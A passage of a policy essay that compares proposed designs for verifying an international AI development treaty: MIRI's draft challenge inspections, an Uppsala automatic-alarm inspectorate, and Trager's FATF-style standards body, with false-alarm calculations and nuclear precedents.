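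Asylum matters most for an engineer in State B, because a government that is hiding a data centre may also ignore its duty to protect her. The United States has made similar offers. A 1949 law let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

However, another clause could put her at risk by requiring the secretariat to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer's report about a secret Chinese data centre would therefore go to the Chinese government. The draft protects whistleblowers' identities, and they could report anonymously, but an account of one team's work might still reveal who wrote it.

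The clause would discourage governments too. If a state gave the secretariat satellite images of a site in China, the Chinese government would receive them. An exception for reports about the recipient would fix most of this problem, but it would make the secretariat less open with the two governments that pay for much of it.

### State A's request

Suppose neither State A nor State B sits on the Council. State A could first raise a formal concern, which State B would have to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days, compared with ten under the chemical weapons treaty. If the answer was poor, State A could go to the Council, which has no deadline. Even if the Council agreed to an inspection the same day, inspectors might not get in until six days after State A raised the concern. In that time, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, twice the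 limit.

State A would do better to skip the question and request an inspection, which the draft appears to allow. State B would then have only 24 hours from the Council's approval. The inspectors could establish a breach by finding more than 16 undeclared H100s, without proving that a training run had taken place. State B might be able to erase its records in a day, but 10,000 H100s fill about 1,250 eight-chip servers. It could hardly remove those unseen if foreign officials reached the site in time to search its lorries.

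State A's main difficulty would be the Council, where it would have to persuade both the United States and China, probably by showing them its satellite images. If State B was a close partner of either, that government could vote no, or keep asking for more information until State B had moved the chips. Researchers have little evidence that powerful allies deter accusers under existing treaties, but the MIRI draft would give two such allies a formal veto.

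If State B were China or the United States, it could block the inspection alone. But the other power would probably treat a veto as a sign of guilt and might respond with sanctions or force. That risk could make vetoes rarer than the voting rule suggests. It would also turn every inspection request into a crisis between the two powers, which would discourage both from making requests.

The procedure would work best against a small state that neither power wanted to protect, and governments would probably use it mostly in such cases, if they used it at all. To check each other, the two powers would rely mostly on the permanent inspectors at declared sites, who could not investigate a secret building.

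### The Uppsala design

The Uppsala researchers start from the opposite worry, that verification should not depend on any government's willingness to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate with a permanent professional staff, like the OPCW's. Its work would have three layers:

- A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with any readings that operators volunteered.
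- Inspectors would visit sites when the data looked odd or a party asked them to, and would make routine visits to the largest facilities.
- Some anomalies in computing activity would start a challenge inspection automatically.

The proposal has no deadlines, no voting rule and no procedure for handling a refusal. It leaves for later the decision on how unusual a reading must be to trigger an inspection.

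The network borrows from the nuclear test ban treaty, whose monitoring system has 337 planned facilities. Inspections triggered automatically by monitoring data would be new, though. Under the test ban, a party must request an inspection and win an approval vote, even when the data is good.

Much of the data would also come from the country under suspicion. State B's government could leave the hidden building out of its grid figures, or the building could have its own gas turbines. Chip export records are harder to falsify because other countries keep them. They might show that 10,000 chips had gone missing in State B, but not where they were. The automatic trigger would therefore be better at detecting misuse at known sites than at finding secret ones.

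Staffing could be another problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. An AI inspectorate would need staff who could tell suspicious readings from strange but innocent ones, because the innocent ones would be much more common.

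### False alarms

Suppose that the network watches 1,000 sites and one of them is breaking the rules. Each month the network has a 90% chance of raising an alarm about the violator, and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm about each honest site. The expected number of alarms is:

(1 × 0.9) + (999 × 0.01) = 0.9 + 9.99 = 10.89

That is about 11 alarms a month, of which about 8% (0.9 ÷ 10.89) are real. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are so many more honest sites, even though each honest site rarely triggers an alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

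If every alarm led to a visit, the inspectorate would make about 130 visits a year. A country with 400 of the sites could expect 48 false alarms, more than twice the 20 inspections it would have to accept under the MIRI draft.

The system looks more tolerable to an honest operator. Each site would get a false alarm about once every eight years. Because most alarms are false, an inspection after one would hardly count as an accusation, which would spare governments much of the embarrassment of an inspection that finds nothing.

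It would still waste a lot of inspectors' time. In the accuser's calculation used earlier, a visit after a raw alarm is worth −6.5, even if it does as little political damage as a routine inspection. This still assumes that inspectors prove a real violation 60% of the time and that proof is worth 100. The first response to an alarm should therefore be less demanding than a visit.

An alarm could first trigger an automatic order to preserve records, since logs are the evidence a violator could destroy most quickly. The operator would then have a few days to explain the reading and supply the relevant logs. If the explanation was inadequate, the secretariat could check the site against other sources, such as satellite images, chip registers and a supplier's delivery records. Suppose each of these two checks clears 80% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real ones.

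| Stage | Real cases per month | False alarms per month | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alarm | 0.90 | 9.99 | 8% |
| After the operator's explanation | 0.81 | 2.00 | 29% |
| After comparison with other information | 0.73 | 0.40 | 65% |

The inspectorate would then make about one visit a month, and each visit would be worth about 31 instead of −6.5. The checks would reduce the chance of catching the violator in a given month from 90% to 73%, but if the violation continued for three months, the chance of catching the violator in that time would be about 98%.

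These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that errors are independent. An honest laboratory with inefficient software might set off the alarm every month for the same reason, and a violator that had evaded the network once might keep evading it. Inspectors could learn to recognise the honest laboratory's pattern after one visit, but to catch the violator they would need to make some visits that did not depend on alarms.

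### Features that might get procedures used

Automatic triggers are one of five features that could help with the reasons governments have for not requesting inspections.

| Feature | Reason for disuse that it addresses | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Retaliation; a powerful ally; exposure of intelligence | None for inspections | False alarms; data from the suspected state |
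| Inspection started by the secretariat | Retaliation; exposure of intelligence | IAEA special inspections; the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria | The organisation's head may not dare |
| Routine quota | Fear of a false clean bill; retaliation; loss of habit | INF and New START | Covered only known sites; New START visits ended when relations broke down |
| Stop vote | A powerful ally on the council | Chemical weapons treaty | No state has ever made a request |
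| Outside complaints | A government's diplomatic costs | Aarhus Convention; USMCA labour mechanism | Outsiders seldom know about secret sites; backlogs |

The secretariat in the MIRI draft can bring a case to the Council but cannot order an inspection. The IAEA's Director General had more power, since he could request access to North Korea's waste sites himself. The Council could also recall the head of the secretariat, which would give the head a reason not to pursue either of the Council's two members. A fixed term without recall would reduce that pressure.

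A secretariat would probably find it easier to send a mission that accused nobody. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria started without a formal accusation, and an AI secretariat's visits after alarms could start that way too. The secretariat would still eventually have to find the host in breach, and the host might stop cooperating once it saw that coming.

A stop vote would work differently in such a small Council. If an inspection went ahead unless both the United States and China voted against it, each power would in effect have a right to inspect the other, up to 20 times a year, because an accuser on the Council would never vote to block its own request. State A would also get its inspection unless both powers objected. The change would remove the veto that makes the current draft so unlikely to work between the two powers, but they might reject it for that reason.

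Even without a veto, a state would still have to accuse another to trigger an inspection. No state has done so under the chemical weapons treaty, where an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. Quotas of inspections that require no accusation would better solve this problem. The MIRI draft caps inspections at 20 a year, but negotiators could make some of them guaranteed. For example, each power could choose five buildings to inspect in the other's territory each year, without a vote or a stated reason.

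Governments would find visits to undeclared buildings much harder to accept than the INF Treaty's visits to known sites. The Vienna Document is a closer precedent, because it lets a state inspect a military area. Governments would probably want to exclude some secret military sites, which would give a violator a good reason to put its data centre in one. Managed access to these sites would be safer than excluding them, because inspectors could rule out the presence of thousands of AI chips in a building without seeing much else.

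Quotas and automatic alarms would also work well together. Of 20 visits to a country, the secretariat could choose 15 using the alarms and a lottery, and other states could choose five. If the secretariat announced all 20 in the same way, the host would not know whether a visit came from a spy's report or an unusual meter reading. Other states could then act on their intelligence without revealing that they had any, and inspectors would visit some sites where the host had fooled the sensors.

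Outside complaints would be most useful as a source of leads. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers but gives them no right to a decision or even a reply. It could borrow the short deadlines of the USMCA labour mechanism and require the secretariat to tell the whistleblower promptly whether it was taking the case further, without revealing the evidence. As with alarms, most complaints from the public would be mistaken, so a first check that takes little effort would be just as necessary.

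### Is such a treaty attainable?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside whether the United States and China would agree to their treaty. Other writers consider this the main problem.

Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2025 Oxford report on verification, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In a December 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which the Greek site Zougla republished in translation, he argues that the United States and China each seem to think they must outpace the other, and that distrust has overshadowed their talks on safety. He instead proposes an international standards body, which he thinks governments could set up within months.

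The proposed body would adopt safety standards, certify countries whose laws met them and identify those whose laws did not. It would not send inspectors to companies. The standards might require outside evaluations of models, for example, or strict supervision of AI systems that develop their successors. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed an earlier version of this idea, drawing on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime.

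Trager's main example is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so there was no treaty to ratify. It puts countries with weak controls on grey or black lists, and banks often stop doing business in blacklisted countries to avoid fines. It has grown from 16 to 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. For AI, the pressure would come from suppliers. For example, the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

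Governments' recent proposals are closer to Trager's than to MIRI's. AI came up in almost two-thirds of leaders' speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to *Look to the Skies*, an article in a UN Foundation newsletter. Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention, Britain a set of global principles, and Germany and Singapore mandatory testing and incident reports. None of the proposals it lists is for international inspections. Lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings make work on international rules urgent.

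Negotiations on autonomous weapons also support the sceptics. UN talks began in 2013, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* reports a recent setback in the effort to agree a binding treaty. Military AI may be an especially hard subject for negotiators, but inspecting a rival's most advanced data centres is an especially hard subject too.

The table shows how the three designs would deal with State A's suspicion.

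| Question | MIRI draft | Uppsala design | Trager's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start an investigation? | Any party; the secretariat can refer a case | Any party, the inspectorate or an automatic alarm | The body assesses countries' laws |
| Who decides? | The United States and China, by consensus | Not specified | The members |
| How soon could inspectors arrive? | Within 24 hours of a decision | Not specified | No inspections of companies |
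| What if State B refuses to cooperate? | Possible sanctions or force | Not specified | Possible loss of certification and AI trade |

A standards body could tell State A whether State B's laws required companies to declare their data centres. Those laws are public, so checking them would be easy, as Trager says, but checking whether State B's government itself obeyed them would be much harder. Trager suggests collecting data from companies that supply computing power and from leading developers, but a secret state data centre might involve neither. He accepts that the system would have gaps.

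The body would still have an advantage over a challenge procedure if it assessed every country in turn, because State A would not have to accuse anyone. State B could also lose its supply of chips after a poor assessment, even if nobody found the hidden building. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. But they are also best able to resist a blacklist, so the threat of one would be strongest against states that matter less.

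### Trust and the nuclear record

The Australian Institute of International Affairs article *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* objects that states associate AI with survival and military advantage, so restraint depends on trust rather than engineering, and that this trust doesn't exist. It asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was observing it.

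That example is partly an engineering problem, because better verification would let Washington confirm it. The INF inspections were valuable because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, but both still had to agree to them. Russia's exclusion of American inspectors in 2022 shows that a verification system can collapse for political reasons even when its methods work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) is more optimistic, and responds to claims that nobody could monitor a slowdown. "Ready" is fair for counting chips in declared buildings, but too strong for checking what those chips have been used for.

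*The Perils of Pausing AI*, a commentary in the conservative American outlet Washington Free Beacon, uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when the treaty began, and four more have since acquired the bomb. The commentary argues that American military protection did much more than the treaty to discourage other countries from doing so.

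Three of those four countries, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined, so they are poor evidence that the treaty's inspections failed. North Korea did join, and inspectors found discrepancies in its first declaration, but it built a bomb anyway. Detection did not lead to compliance, which is a serious warning for an AI treaty. It should worry MIRI most, because its researchers believe one superintelligent system anywhere could be fatal. They propose denying AI chips to non-members and requiring a withdrawing state to give up its chip clusters during a 12-month notice period, but North Korea's example suggests that a determined government might refuse to hand them over.

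Controlling the supply of chips could reduce the need for inspections. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. As the old chips wore out or were retired, a secret training run would become harder. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more because the industry depends on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it relies on one German firm for their mirrors.

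Inspectors would then spend more time at a few known factories, where routine visits have worked best. The old chips would still be a problem for years, and State B's hidden building might be full of them. The group argues that training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to disguise as ordinary work. Catching smaller violations would still require someone to request an inspection.

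The proposals are less opposed than they first appear, because Trager presents his standards body as a foundation for further measures and the MIRI researchers suggest reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The MIRI researchers also recommend immediate steps, including hotlines between American and Chinese officials, work on ways to track chips, and research on verification. Governments could start that research before they agree on a treaty, so that inspectors would not have to wait years afterwards for working methods.
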